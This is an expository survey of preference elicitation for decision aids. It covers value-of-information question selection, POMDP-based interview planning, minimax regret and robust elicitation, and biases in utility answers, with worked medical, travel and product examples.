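Linear utilities are far easier to learn. They are additive utilities in which every local value function is a straight line, so d weights describe a user's preferences. Zilberstein and colleagues show that learning such a function to within an error of ε for every outcome takes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) comparisons. The aid must distinguish roughly (1/ε)^(d−1) sets of weights, and each comparison has three possible answers (the first, the second, or no difference), so Q comparisons can separate at most 3^Q sets.

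With 6 objectives and an error of 0.05, there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million sets of weights, ignoring the constant in the formula, and separating them takes at least 14 comparisons. Reducing the error to 0.005 adds only about ten more. Zilberstein and colleagues' own method took about 40 comparisons with real participants. The lower bound applies to learning the whole function, so an aid for a single decision may need far fewer comparisons, as in the simplified prostate case, where one question at 0.64 was enough.

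### When the form does not fit

A compact utility function needs fewer questions because it rules out some preferences in advance, but some users will have those preferences. Suppose an upgrade to business class is worth 0.05 to a traveller on a two-hour flight and 0.30 on a ten-hour flight, and the extra fare lowers his utility by 0.10 on either. He should fly economy on the short flight and business on the long one. An additive aid gives the upgrade the same value on every flight. If it learns 0.05, it will always book economy, and he will lose 0.20 in utility on each long flight. If it learns 0.30, it will always book business, and he will lose 0.05 on each short one. No single value gets both flights right, so more questions about the upgrade will not help. They may only make the aid more certain that the upgrade has one value.

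The evidence for simple additive preferences is poor. Chajewska and Koller report that earlier attempts to find additive structure in collections of elicited utilities mostly failed. Their data came from *Can Preference Scores for Discrete States Be Used to Derive Preference Scores* (1997), in which Kuppermann, Shiboski and colleagues asked 121 pregnant women who were choosing between CVS and amniocentesis to value whole sequences of events as well as the separate states within them. A weighted sum of the scores for the separate states explained 82% to 85% of the variation in the women's *average* rating-scale scores for whole sequences. Such a sum can still be wrong for an individual, and Kuppermann and colleagues concluded that interviewers should ask about the sequences themselves when the decision is for an individual patient.

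Medicine's standard additive model is the *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY), which multiplies the time spent in each state of health by the utility of that state and adds up the results. Kongnakorn, Sainfort and Jacko (2005), in *Preference Measurement for Multistate Health Profiles*, note that earlier research found violations of the independence this sum requires. People's preferences may also depend on whether health is improving or declining, how fast it changes, and how bad it is at its worst and at the end. The sum of rewards in a Markov decision process has the same additive form, so a reward that depends only on the present state cannot represent the preferences of a patient who minds the decline itself. Developers can add recent history to the state, but then there are more states to value.

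Chajewska and Koller recommend asking a few redundant questions after fitting the function and comparing the answers with its predictions. For the traveller, one question about an upgrade on a ten-hour flight would expose the problem. The extra questions use up some of the patience that the compact form was meant to save, and a mismatch can have more than one cause. The linear utilities that Zilberstein and colleagues fitted to each participant matched 75.8% of that person's answers to further questions. Some of the misses may reflect nonlinear preferences, and others may be slips by people who would answer differently if asked again.

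## Choosing questions by their expected value

A compact utility function leaves fewer values to elicit, but asking about all of them can still take a long interview, and many of the answers would not change the advice. In 2000, Chajewska and colleagues therefore proposed merging the interview with the decision, so that each answer helps determine the next question.

### The method, step by step

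The aid starts from a *prior over utilities*, a probability distribution over the utility functions a new user might have. It finds the best decision under this distribution and estimates how much utility the user would lose, on average, if the interview stopped there. If this expected loss is below a set threshold, the aid recommends that decision. Otherwise it calculates the value of information of each possible query, asks the one with the highest value, and updates the distribution by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of utility functions that fit the answer and lowers that of the others. It then repeats these steps with the updated distribution.

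Finding the best decision is easier than it sounds, because the aid needs only the mean utility of each outcome:

EU(d) = Σₛ Pr(s | d) · E[u(s)]

Here E[u(s)] is the average utility of outcome s over all the utility functions the user might have. Expected utility is a sum of utilities multiplied by fixed probabilities, so the aid gets the same result whether it averages the utilities first or calculates the expected utility under each possible utility function and then averages those. The spread around the mean doesn't affect the current decision, but it strongly affects whether another question is worth asking.

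If the aid in the simplified prostate case assigns equal probability to every utility for leakage between 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5, so waiting (0.851) beats surgery (0.833). The recommendation would be the same if the man's utility were known to be 0.5, but then no question could improve it.

Now suppose the aid asks whether the man's utility for leakage is above 0.64, using a standard gamble with the odds fixed at that level. There is a 36% chance that it is. His utility then lies between 0.64 and 1, with a mean of 0.82, and surgery beats waiting by 0.910 to 0.886. If his utility is below 0.64, the aid still recommends waiting. The question therefore has a 36% chance of improving the decision by about 0.024, which makes it worth about 0.0085. The same calculation for other levels gives:

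| Level in the question | Chance that the man's utility is higher | Advice if it is higher | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | Wait | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | Surgery | 0.0073 |
| 0.64 | 0.36 | Surgery | 0.0085 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | Surgery | 0.0068 |

The best level to ask about is 0.64, where surgery and waiting tie, because only a question there correctly separates men who should have surgery from men who should wait. A question at 0.50 wrongly groups men between 0.50 and 0.64 with those who should have surgery, and a question at 0.80 wrongly groups men between 0.64 and 0.80 with those who should wait.

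Chajewska and colleagues proved a general version of this. In their prenatal model, the aid chooses among *strategies*, which are complete plans such as having amniocentesis and ending the pregnancy only if the result shows Down's syndrome. As the utility of a single outcome rises, the expected utility of each strategy changes along a straight line. The most valuable utility level to ask about for that outcome is always one where two of these lines cross. If k strategies could be best, the aid has to check at most 2k − 1 levels for each outcome, instead of every number between 0 and 1. The basic proof assumes that a user's utilities for different outcomes are independent. That is doubtful for two outcomes that both involve a child with Down's syndrome, so Chajewska and colleagues also give an approximate method for correlated utilities.

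The stopping rule limits the average loss over possible users, but an individual user can lose more. In the prostate case, the expected loss before any question is also 0.0085, because one accurate answer at the tie would remove it. An aid with a threshold of 0.01 would therefore recommend waiting without asking anything. A man who did not mind leakage (a utility of 1) would lose 0.047 by following that advice.

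### A test on 51 women's utilities

Chajewska and colleagues tested the method on the recorded utilities of the 51 pregnant women. They divided the women into five groups, estimated the prior from four of them, tested the aid on the fifth, and rotated the groups (five-fold cross-validation). The women's recorded utilities supplied the answers to the aid's questions. They ran the test separately for each maternal age, once with a threshold of 0.02 for the expected loss and once with a looser one. The ranges below show how the averages varied with age.

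| | Looser threshold | Threshold of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Fewest and most questions | 2 and 16 | 3 and 16 |
| Average loss of utility | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest loss of utility | 0.28 | 0.087 |

These are short interviews for a model with 108 outcomes. The worst case at the looser threshold is troubling, though, because a utility loss of 0.28 is as bad as exchanging the best outcome for a gamble with a 28% chance of the worst. The tighter threshold reduced the largest loss by more than two thirds and added about four or five questions to the average interview, which seems worthwhile for a decision of this kind. The aid also usually overestimated the remaining loss, so it tended to ask more questions than necessary.

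The questions were also fairly easy. An ordinary standard gamble interview closes in on the point where the user is indifferent, which is where people's answers are least reliable. This aid asks about the point where two strategies tie, which is often far from a woman's own utility. The first question was on average 0.41 away from her indifference point, the second 0.21 and the third 0.13. The average over 20 questions was 0.21.

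Each of Chajewska and Koller's test groups had only about ten women, all from one prenatal diagnosis centre in San Francisco. With so little data, the researchers could not estimate how utilities for different outcomes vary together, so they fitted a separate bell curve to the utilities for each outcome. They also assumed that women's utilities do not depend on their age. The answers in the experiment came from records and were always consistent with them, whereas a patient can misunderstand a question or change her mind halfway through. The experiment is good evidence that a few accurate answers can be enough, but it did not test whether patients would give accurate answers to this aid.

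### Learning from earlier users

Developers can estimate the prior from existing databases, since many medical research centres already collect patients' utilities to analyse the costs and benefits of new treatments.

An earlier method used such a database to sort users into groups. In *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, first published in 1998, Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (2013) worked with 55 complete utility functions from the same prenatal study, each covering 22 outcomes. To group the women, they measured how much utility each of two women would lose by following the strategy that was best for the other, and took the average. By this measure, two women with very different utilities are close together if the same strategy suits both. This can happen because even a large disagreement about a very unlikely outcome may not affect the decision. The model allowed 18 strategies,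 but only four were best for anybody in the database.

The researchers then built a *decision tree*, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that assigns a new user to a group. In each question, she either says which of two outcomes she prefers or compares an outcome with a fixed gamble. The tree for teenagers needed at most six questions and the tree for 45-year-olds at most five. Down's syndrome is so rare in teenagers' pregnancies that only an extreme view of it would change the usual advice to have no test, so the most important question for them was about that outcome. Attitudes to miscarriage and abortion mattered more for 45-year-olds, whose trees also made larger errors because small differences in utility were more likely to change the best strategy.

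The method from 2000, at its looser threshold, matched the average loss of these trees with far fewer questions. Unlike a fixed tree, it also estimates how much each user still stands to lose.

Chajewska and Koller built a more flexible prior from several overlapping bell curves, one for each type of user. Each answer then changes both the probability that the user belongs to each type and the estimate of her utilities. The aid can also use the prior to correct for careless answers by moving unusual values closer to those of similar users. This helps if the unusual value was a mistake but makes the estimate worse for someone whose preferences really are unusual.

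Both approaches depend on new users resembling those in the database. A decision tree puts every user in one of its groups, even if none fits. Chajewska and Koller suggest that the aid should identify users with improbable utility functions and ask them more questions. But it can identify them only from their answers, and a three-question interview provides very few. Suppose everyone in a prostate database had given leakage a utility above 0.7. An aid that relied on this database would recommend surgery without asking anything, and a man who gave leakage a utility of 0.3 would lose 0.044. Asking every user one or two fixed questions, whatever their calculated value, would catch some of these cases.

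### The problem with averaging utilities

A more basic problem with using mean utilities is that an average over several possible people can depend on the unit chosen for each person's utility scale, and that choice is arbitrary.

Suppose a user is equally likely to be one of two types. The first type gives option A a utility of 0.60 and option B 0.50. The second gives A 0.50 and B 0.65. The averages are 0.55 for A and 0.575 for B, so the aid recommends B. Doubling the first type's utilities, to 1.20 and 1.00, leaves that type's preferences unchanged but raises the averages to 0.85 for A and 0.825 for B, so the aid recommends A.

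Setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1 for everybody rules out this kind of rescaling by assuming that the distance between the two is the same for every possible user. In their 1998 work, Chajewska and colleagues used the pregnant woman's own death as the zero point and noted that this common practice presumes death is equally bad for everyone. Boutilier concedes in a footnote to his 2002 paper that averaging requires assumptions about how utilities are calibrated, and suggests that uneasy readers think of utilities as sums of money.

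In a thesis at Durham University, Houlding (2008) defends averaging for people who are unsure of their own preferences, arguing that if they accept the usual axioms of utility theory, they should maximize the expected value of an uncertain, or "adaptive", utility. An aid with a prior drawn from other people's answers still has to put those people's utilities on a common scale. The choice of scale matters less as the user answers more questions, and it stops mattering once the same option is best under every utility function that remains possible.

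### When one question is not enough

Calculating the value of one question at a time can also fail. Boutilier illustrates this with a problem with seven decisions and seven outcomes. Each of the first six decisions leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Decision 1 leads to outcome 1 or 2, decision 2 to outcome 2 or 3, and so on up to decision 6, which leads to outcome 6 or 1. Decision 7 always leads to outcome 7.

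The aid has information that the user likes two neighbouring outcomes in the ring and dislikes the other four, but not which two. On average, a liked outcome has a utility of 0.95 and a disliked one 0.05. Outcome 7 is a safe alternative worth 0.75. Without more information, each of the six risky decisions has an expected utility of 0.35, so the aid should choose decision 7.

Suppose the decision aid asks whether the user likes outcome 6, and she says yes. The other outcome she likes must be 5 or 1. Decision 5, which leads to outcome 5 or 6, is worth 0.95 if she likes outcome 5 and 0.50 if she does not. Its average value is 0.725, still slightly below the safe decision's 0.75. If she dislikes outcome 6, four pairs remain possible and the best risky decision is worth only 0.50. Neither answer changes the recommendation, so the question has no value on its own. The same is true of every other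 question.

A second question can change the decision. If the user likes outcome 6, asking about outcome 5 identifies the pair, and the aid can choose a decision worth 0.95. Otherwise the aid needs three questions in total, so the average is about 2.7. Boutilier subtracts 0.02 for each question. With accurate answers, the full interview is worth about 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, compared with 0.75 for asking nothing.

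An aid that asks a question only when its individual value exceeds the burden of asking it will never begin this interview. The stopping rule from the prenatal work would at least detect a problem, because the expected loss from choosing decision 7 is 0.20. But if every question scores zero, the aid cannot use the scores to choose which one to ask.

Looking two questions ahead would be enough here. Boutilier notes that developers could extend the 2000 method this way, but the aid would have to do the extra calculations during the interview, and they grow quickly with the number of questions considered. He designed the example to make one-step scoring fail, so it does not show how often the problem arises in real decisions. The problem is most likely when a safe option is good enough that only several pieces of information together could justify giving it up.

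### Planning the whole interview

Boutilier's own solution treats elicitation as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a Markov decision process in which the decision maker cannot see the current state directly. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which stays the same during the interview. At each step, the decision maker can ask a query, which carries a penalty and produces an answer, or make a final decision, which ends the process and gives the user its expected utility.

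The aid's knowledge at any point is a probability distribution P over utility functions. The value of having that knowledge, lightly adapting Boutilier's notation, is the larger of two quantities:

- the expected utility of the best decision available now, max over d of EU(d, P)
- the value of the best query, max over q of −c(q) + γ Σᵣ Pr(r | q, P) · V(Pᵣ)

In the second line, c(q) is the cost of query q, r is a possible answer, Pᵣ is the distribution after that answer, V(Pᵣ) is the value of continuing from there, and γ is the discount factor. Because V(Pᵣ) includes the benefit of later questions, the aid can ask a question that is useless on its own but prepares for a valuable later one.

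The formulation also allows for wrong answers through a *response model*, which gives the probability of each answer for a user with given utilities. If users answer incorrectly 3% of the time, the rate in Boutilier's tests, a man in the prostate case who reports a utility above 0.64 has about a 95% chance of actually having one, up from 36% before the question. The aid still allows for the possibility that his utility is lower, so later answers can correct a mistake.

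Solving the problem exactly is not feasible, because the utilities and the levels the aid can ask about both vary continuously. Boutilier instead trained approximate formulas for the value of each type of query. In a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, training took over three hours on a computer of the time, but the aid could then choose its next step in a few hundredths of a second. He also tried a problem with 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, and one in which software bids for four goods at three possible prices each, which gives 81 combinations of bids.

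Boutilier called the results preliminary. They mainly show how closely the approximate values satisfy the equations, and do not include a systematic comparison with one-step questioning. The aid usually asked few questions, but it frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical ones, and it sometimes kept asking about an outcome after it had enough information to decide. He blamed the rough approximations. This is plausible because the average error in the seven-decision problem was about 0.025, which is enough to make a useless question look worthwhile when the penalty for asking is only 0.02.

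### Questions for larger sets of options

Later researchers have often returned to scoring one question at a time. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, including Boutilier, did so in *Gradient-Based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2020) for recommender systems, which may have to choose among millions of items. They mention Boutilier's POMDP formulation but prefer the one-step score because it is simpler and commonly used. Their prior typically comes from other users' past behaviour. The system shows the user two or more items and asks which one she likes best. In the response model, she is more likely to answer mistakenly when the items have similar utilities.

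The main obstacle at this scale is the number of possible questions. A catalogue of a million items contains about 500 billion pairs, too many to score while a user waits. Vendrov and colleagues describe a shortcut that Viappiani and Boutilier published in 2010. It starts with any two items, finds what the system would recommend after each possible answer, and uses those two recommendations as the next pair to compare. If users answer without error, repeating this step never lowers the value of the question. But each step requires a search of the whole catalogue. The 2020 method avoids this by treating the items' attributes as continuous numbers, adjusting them gradually to raise the question's value, and then replacing the imaginary items with the nearest real ones. In tests, it performed about as well as the best methods that search actual items.

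Some systems choose the question that should provide the most information about the user's preferences in general. This is often easier to calculate, but Vendrov and colleagues point out that only a small part of that information may affect the recommendation. In the prostate table, a question at 0.50 divides the possible utilities evenly and provides one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can give. A question at 0.64 provides only 0.94 bits but is worth more to the patient, because it separates men who should have surgery from men who should wait.

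Researchers have adapted value of information to other kinds of conversation, including interviews in which a language model writes the questions. *Optimal Value of Information Based Elicitation During Negotiation* (Mohammad and Nakadai, 2019) applies it to software that negotiates for someone and can consult that person along the way. Its method finds the best outcome to ask about and the best level at which to ask, whereas earlier methods chose from a fixed list of questions.

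The form of the question matters too. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) represent the user's unknown utility function with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions that does not assume utility is linear. At each step, the aid picks the item with the largest expected improvement over the best one so far. They compared four ways of asking about it. Users could compare the new item with their current favourite, place it in a full ranking of all the items seen so far, sort the items below their favourite into groups from better to worse, or rank only the top few. Ranking produced better models of users' utilities, and people preferred it to comparing pairs or sorting into groups.

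For their prior, Zintgraf and colleagues initially assumed that all objectives mattered equally and that utility rose linearly with each, so they did not need a database of earlier users. These assumptions greatly improved the early recommendations but limited the model later, so the researchers advise developers to drop them after the first few answers.

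## Deciding well when the user's values are only partly known

A developer with no data from earlier users has little basis for a prior over utilities. The aid can instead keep every utility function that fits the user's answers so far, without treating any as more likely than another. Because it has no probabilities with which to average over these functions, it calculates the largest loss each option could cause and chooses the option whose largest loss is smallest.

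### Maximum regret

Suppose a traveller's answers show that flight A is worth between $800 and $1,000 to her and flight B between $980 and $1,200. If the aid books B, she loses at most $20, which happens if B is worth $980 and A is worth $1,000. If it books A, she could lose as much as $400. These figures are the *maximum regret* of each option, and B is the *minimax regret* choice because its maximum regret is smaller.

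The aid can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking questions. Further questions could at best reveal that A is better and save the traveller $20. If answering another question would take time and trouble worth more than $20 to her, the aid should book B, even though B's value to her is still uncertain by $220.

Boutilier and colleagues, in their 2006 work on product configuration, define the criterion in three stages. Let U be the set of utility functions that are still possible:

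- The regret of choosing x instead of x′ is R(x, x′) = max over u in U of u(x′) − u(x).
- The maximum regret of x is MR(x) = max over x′ of R(x, x′).
- The minimax regret choice is the x with the smallest MR(x).

Each comparison uses the same u for both options, which matters in the simplified prostate case because the values of surgery and waiting both depend on the utility of leakage. If that utility could be anything from 0 to 1, surgery could be worse than waiting by up to 0.083 (at 0), and waiting could be worse than surgery by up to 0.047 (at 1). Waiting has the smaller maximum regret, so the aid should recommend it. The aid with a uniform prior gave the same advice, and it asked no questions when the threshold for expected loss was 0.01. An aid that applies the same threshold to maximum regret has to ask, because 0.047 is above 0.01.

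### Two kinds of caution

Most research on decisions with an imprecisely specified MDP uses a different rule, *maximin*, which chooses the option with the highest worst-case value. In the flight example, it also picks B, because $980 is more than $800. The two rules can disagree, however. Suppose the man with prostate cancer has said only that his utility for leakage is above 0.5:

| Option | Expected utility if leakage is 0.5 | Expected utility if leakage is 1 | Maximum regret |
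|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 0.833 | 0.953 | 0.018 |
| Waiting | 0.851 | 0.906 | 0.047 |

The maximin choice is waiting, which is worth at least 0.851. The minimax regret choice is surgery, because the man can lose much more by wrongly waiting than by wrongly having the operation. Using maximin amounts to assuming that he dislikes leakage as much as his answers allow. Regan and Boutilier prefer minimax regret because it penalizes a policy for a bad result only if another policy would have done better for the same user.

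Maximin is also a poor guide to whether the aid should ask anything. Before the man's first answer, waiting guarantees him 0.796, which is its value if leakage has a utility of 0. Whatever level the aid asks about, he may reply that his utility is lower. A utility of 0 would then still be possible, so the guarantee would not change, and by this measure no question is worth asking.

*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves that asking questions cannot raise the worst-case guarantee when utility is linear and the user can blend the options freely. Suppose a shipper can divide its freight in any proportion between a cheap carrier, which scores 1 on price and 0 on speed, and a fast one with the opposite scores. An even split is worth 0.5 whatever weight the shipper puts on price. If that weight is 0.5, every split is worth 0.5, so no set of questions can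 raise the guarantee that holds for every possible shipper. Questions would still help a shipper that cares mostly about price, and they would reduce its maximum regret.

Minimax regret requires no prior, but it does require a common scale for all the utility functions it considers. In the earlier example with two possible types of user, option A was worth 0.60 to the first type and 0.50 to the second, and option B was worth 0.50 and 0.65. B has the smaller maximum regret, 0.10 against 0.15. Doubling the first type's utilities changes nobody's preferences, but it raises B's maximum regret to 0.20 and makes A the choice.

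The choice can also depend on options that the aid does not recommend. On the original scale, adding an option C worth 0.80 to the first type and nothing to the second makes the maximum regrets 0.20 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.65 for C, so the aid switches from B to A. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge this objection and the common complaint that the criterion is too cautious. They answer the complaint about caution with experiments in which a moderate number of questions brings the regret close to zero.

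### When only the rewards are unknown

In a Markov decision process, the options are whole policies and the unknown is the reward function. Regan and Boutilier describe a policy by its *visitation frequencies* f(s, a), the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The policy's value, written r·f, is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward r(s, a).

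For example, suppose a plan of yearly biopsies leads to 8 biopsies and 0.2 years of undetected cancer, and a plan with a biopsy every three years leads to 3 biopsies and 0.5 years. (The numbers are invented and already discounted.) The man's answers imply that a biopsy lowers his utility by between 0.01 and 0.05, and a year of undetected cancer by between 0.2 and 0.6. Yearly biopsies could be better by up to 0.13, if biopsies bother him as little, and undetected cancer as much, as his answers allow. In the opposite case they would be worse by 0.19. Of these two plans, the aid should recommend a biopsy every three years.

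The general definition has the same three stages as before. Here ℛ is the set of reward functions that are still possible, and g is a rival policy:

- R(f, r) = max over g of r·g − r·f
- MR(f, ℛ) = max over r in ℛ of R(f, r)
- MMR(ℛ) = min over f of MR(f, ℛ)

The transition probabilities do not appear in any of these lines. They only limit which frequencies f and g are possible, through one equation for each state s:

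Σₐ f(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ Pr(s | s′, a′) · f(s′, a′)

Here α(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the second sum covers every state and action that can lead to s. Developers can write these equations once for all users, but each new user brings a new set ℛ, which is the reason for calling preference elicitation a bottleneck. Even a guarantee of zero maximum regret means little if the probabilities in the equations are wrong.

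The number of possible pairs of a reward function and a rival policy is usually far too large to check one by one. Regan and Boutilier use *constraint generation*, which builds up a short list of the pairs that matter by repeating two steps:

1. Find the policy with the smallest maximum regret against the pairs on the list.
2. Find the reward function and rival policy that cause this policy the most regret. If that regret is higher than the figure from step 1, add the pair to the list and start again. If it is the same, the policy is optimal.

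Step 1 is about as easy as solving an ordinary MDP. Step 2 is harder because it requires solving for the rewards and the rival policy together, with a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action. Maximin can be solved one time step at a time, which avoids this difficulty. That method doesn't work for regret because it would let the rewards change from step to step, when the user has only one reward function.

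Regan and Boutilier make step 2 faster by letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. In their tests, the resulting error in minimax regret averaged well under 10%. The approximation can underestimate the worst case but never overestimate it, so an aid that relies on it may understate the user's maximum loss.

To reduce the regret, the aid asks bound queries of the form "Is r(s, a) at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the range still possible, so each answer halves that range. The simplest strategy always asks about the reward with the widest range. A better one, called *current solution*, multiplies each range by how often the recommended policy, or the rival that causes it the most regret, visits that state and takes that action, then asks about the reward with the largest product. A reward that neither policy ever collects cannot affect the regret between them.

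The researchers first tried this on 20 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and therefore 50 unknown rewards. The current-solution strategy found a policy with no remaining regret after fewer than 100 questions on average. It usually found a nearly optimal policy before the 50th question, and the remaining questions served to prove that the policy was good. At the end, the combined width of the reward ranges was still 67.8% of its initial value. The widest-range strategy cut this to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly.

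The second test was dividing computing resources between two servers, a problem with 900 rewards. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. On average, the aid asked about 106.5 of the rewards, or 12%, partly because the rewards are structured so that one answer can narrow several ranges. When the researchers used maximin policies to choose the questions, the aid asked about 68% of the rewards and produced worse policies.

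In both tests, a program answered the questions from a known reward function and never made a mistake.

### Choosing among billions of products

Experiments by Boutilier and colleagues show that the method can handle very large sets of options. In their house-buying problem, 20 attributes give nearly 48 million possible houses. A generalized additive utility function reduces the unknowns to 160 numbers. Constraint generation found the first recommendation in half a second, using seven rival houses. In the car-rental problem, which has 62 billion configurations, it took 15 seconds and used 63 rivals.

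The widest-range strategy has the best theoretical guarantee. With n unknown numbers, every n questions at least halve an upper bound on the regret. For the house problem, three halvings, enough to go from 40% of the best achievable utility to 5%, could take 480 questions. The current-solution strategy has no such guarantee, but it reduced the average maximum regret on that problem from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions. In the car problem, it reduced the regret from 18% to under 2% in 80 questions and almost to zero in 160.

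The widest-range strategy did badly on cars because it doesn't account for which combinations of features exist. It may lead to questions about a luxury sedan with a four-cylinder engine, even though the catalogue has no such car. The current-solution strategy limits questions to the recommended product and its strongest rival, both of which are available to the user.

Exact calculation took 83 seconds per question in the car problem, too long for a conversation. Stopping it after five seconds barely affected the quality of the questions. A simpler strategy, which asks about the products with the highest possible utility and the highest guaranteed utility, takes a tenth of a second. It matched the current-solution strategy on houses and did very well on cars.

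Even so, 80 questions are too many for someone renting a car. Boutilier and colleagues concede that 160 may be a lot for a typical consumer, but consider it reasonable when the stakes are high. The prenatal aid with a prior needed fewer than ten questions on average, but its problem was much smaller, and it stopped when the *average* loss was low, which is easier to achieve than a low maximum. These simulated users also answered without error.

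### A trial with real users

Vayanos and colleagues designed their method for about ten questions and for people who sometimes answer inconsistently. Their main example is a housing agency in Los Angeles that must choose a policy for allocating scarce homes. The user compares two options in each question. For each possible question, *robust query selection* finds the best recommendation after the least helpful answer. It then selects the question whose recommendation has the highest guaranteed value. Vayanos and colleagues also develop a version that minimizes regret.

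To allow for mistakes, when a user says they prefer option 1 to option 2, the method concludes only that option 1 is not worse than option 2 by more than some margin. The sum of the margins across all answers must stay within a fixed limit, so the method can tolerate one large mistake or several small ones. A higher limit protects the user against more mistakes but rules out fewer utility functions.

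*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) tested the maximin version on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of the 250 people recruited, 193 remained after checks for careless answers. Participants imagined working in a hospital in May 2020 and helping to choose a policy for deciding which COVID-19 patients would get a critical care bed.

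The researchers used British data to simulate 25 such policies. They described each policy by 16 features, including the life-years it saved and, for each of six age groups, the chances of getting a bed and of surviving. Every participant answered ten questions from the robust method and ten random ones, in an order that varied between participants, with three unrelated puzzles in between. Participants then chose between the policies that the two sets of answers had led to. Random questions were a strong baseline because they had come second to the robust method in earlier simulations.

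Of the 193 participants, 128 answered the robust questions in a sequence that nobody else gave. Johnston and colleagues take this as a sign that people's preferences were diverse enough to justify individual elicitation. This is weak evidence, because ten questions with three possible answers each allow 59,049 sequences, so nearly every sequence would have been unique even if people had clicked at random. The wide variety of policies that participants chose in the final question is stronger evidence, although each person saw only two policies.

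The policies from the robust questions had an average worst-case utility of 0.60, against 0.52 for those from random questions. The difference is clear, but the method chooses its questions to raise this number, which also depends on the method's own assumptions, including linear utility and the size of the error budget. The higher number shows that real people's answers were informative enough to support a stronger guarantee, but not that those people liked the result.

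The final question is the better test of that. Of the 155 participants who had a preference, 94 chose the policy from the robust questions, and 61 (39%) chose the one from random questions despite its lower average guarantee. The other 38, about a fifth of the sample, were indifferent, in some cases because the two policies were identical.

Choosing between two policies doesn't show how satisfied participants were with either one, and Johnston and colleagues do not claim that either policy was a participant's favourite among the 25. About half of the participants worked in healthcare, none of them faced the consequences of their choice, and the questionnaire took 6.5 minutes on average. Both recommendations used maximin, so the study does not show how minimax regret or a Bayesian method would have done with the same people.

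### Regret or a prior

The main advantage of minimax regret over a Bayesian method is that its guarantee holds for every user whose true utility function is in the set. A method with a low expected loss can still serve an individual user badly. Boutilier and colleagues mention that this has caused disputes in procurement, where clients wanted a firm limit on how much money they might be forgoing, however unlikely the loss. They add that bounds on utilities are usually easier to obtain and maintain than a prior.

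The aid has to ask more questions because it gives unusual utilities as much weight as common ones. The extra questions don't help most users, but they protect someone like the man who gives leakage a utility of 0.3 when earlier patients all gave it more than 0.7. They only protect him if the starting bounds include his utility. If a developer sets the bounds at 0.7 and 1 because earlier patients fell in that range, the aid will calculate that surgery carries no possible regret and wrongly recommend it to him.

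Wrong answers are a more serious problem for regret-based aids. Suppose the man whose utility is 0.3 mistakenly says it is above 0.64. A regret-based aid without an error budget discards every lower value, including the true one. It then recommends surgery with a stated maximum regret of zero, and he loses 0.044. A Bayesian aid with a response model would not have ruled out the true value.

The bound queries make such mistakes hard to notice because each question lies inside the range that earlier answers left open, so the user never gets a chance to contradict herself. An aid could occasionally repeat a question or ask about a value it has already ruled out, but that would lengthen an already long interview. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work. The error budget of Vayanos and colleagues is one remedy, but someone has to set its size. Johnston and colleagues could not observe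 participants' true utilities to check their allowance for error, so they chose a larger one than the earlier simulations had used.

Developers can combine approaches. Boutilier and colleagues suggest using a prior to choose the questions and minimax regret to choose the recommendation. In the prostate case, the midpoint strategy would start at 0.5, and the answer could leave a maximum regret of 0.018. With a uniform prior, the aid would start at 0.64, where one answer settles the recommendation. A poor prior might lead the aid to ask less useful questions, but the limit on the man's loss would still depend only on the starting bounds and his answers.

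## When answers and behaviour mislead

The methods described so far assume that a user has a fixed utility function and that the user's answers reflect it, apart from some random error. Real people fit this assumption less well, but most of the tests could not show this because a program supplied the answers.

Suppose a man gives leakage a utility of 0.60 in March and 0.72 in April. He may have been careless on one of the two days. The April interviewer may have used a procedure that raises everybody's answers. He may have had no view about leakage until somebody asked him, and then formed a different one each time. Or he may have met someone who lives with leakage and changed his mind. Two numbers cannot show which of these happened, but further questions can narrow it down:

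| Cause | Same question again | Different procedure | What an aid can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Answers scatter around one value | The average stays the same | Ask again, or use a response model |
| Effect of the procedure | Answers stay shifted in one direction | The average moves | Use several procedures |
| Value formed in the interview | Later answers may follow the first | The average moves | Help the user think before asking for a number |
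| Change over time | Answers agree today and differ next year | The average stays the same on any one day | Ask again later |

### The order of the questions

The usual standard gamble interview worsens the odds step by step, a search method called *titration*. *Ping-pong* instead jumps between high and low chances of the best outcome. *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire* gives the sequence 100%, 10%, 90%. In theory both methods should end at the same number, a requirement that Brazier and Dolan (2005) call procedural invariance in *Evidence of preference construction in a comparison of variants*.

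In *The Effect of Search Procedures on Utility Elicitations*, Lenert, Cher and colleagues (1998) ran a randomized trial to test whether the search procedure used to elicit utilities changes the results. Healthy paid volunteers valued life with severe anaemia and an enlarged spleen, and life with chronic bone pain, both of which can result from Gaucher's disease. They used one of two computer programs that differed only in the search procedure. Average utilities were 0.10 to 0.15 higher with titration. The volunteers also answered time trade-off questions, which ask how much length of life a person would give up to live in full health. Together, the search procedure and the choice between time trade-off and the standard gamble changed the average value of the same state of health by as much as 0.28. The effect of the search procedure persisted when the researchers repeated the test in weeks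 2 and 3.

Asking more questions does not remove a consistent shift in the answers. If random slips are typically about 0.10, averaging ten answers reduces the error from them to about 0.03, but a shift of 0.12 is still 0.12 after a thousand answers. A Bayesian aid whose response model allows only for random slips will concentrate its probability around the wrong value as answers accumulate.

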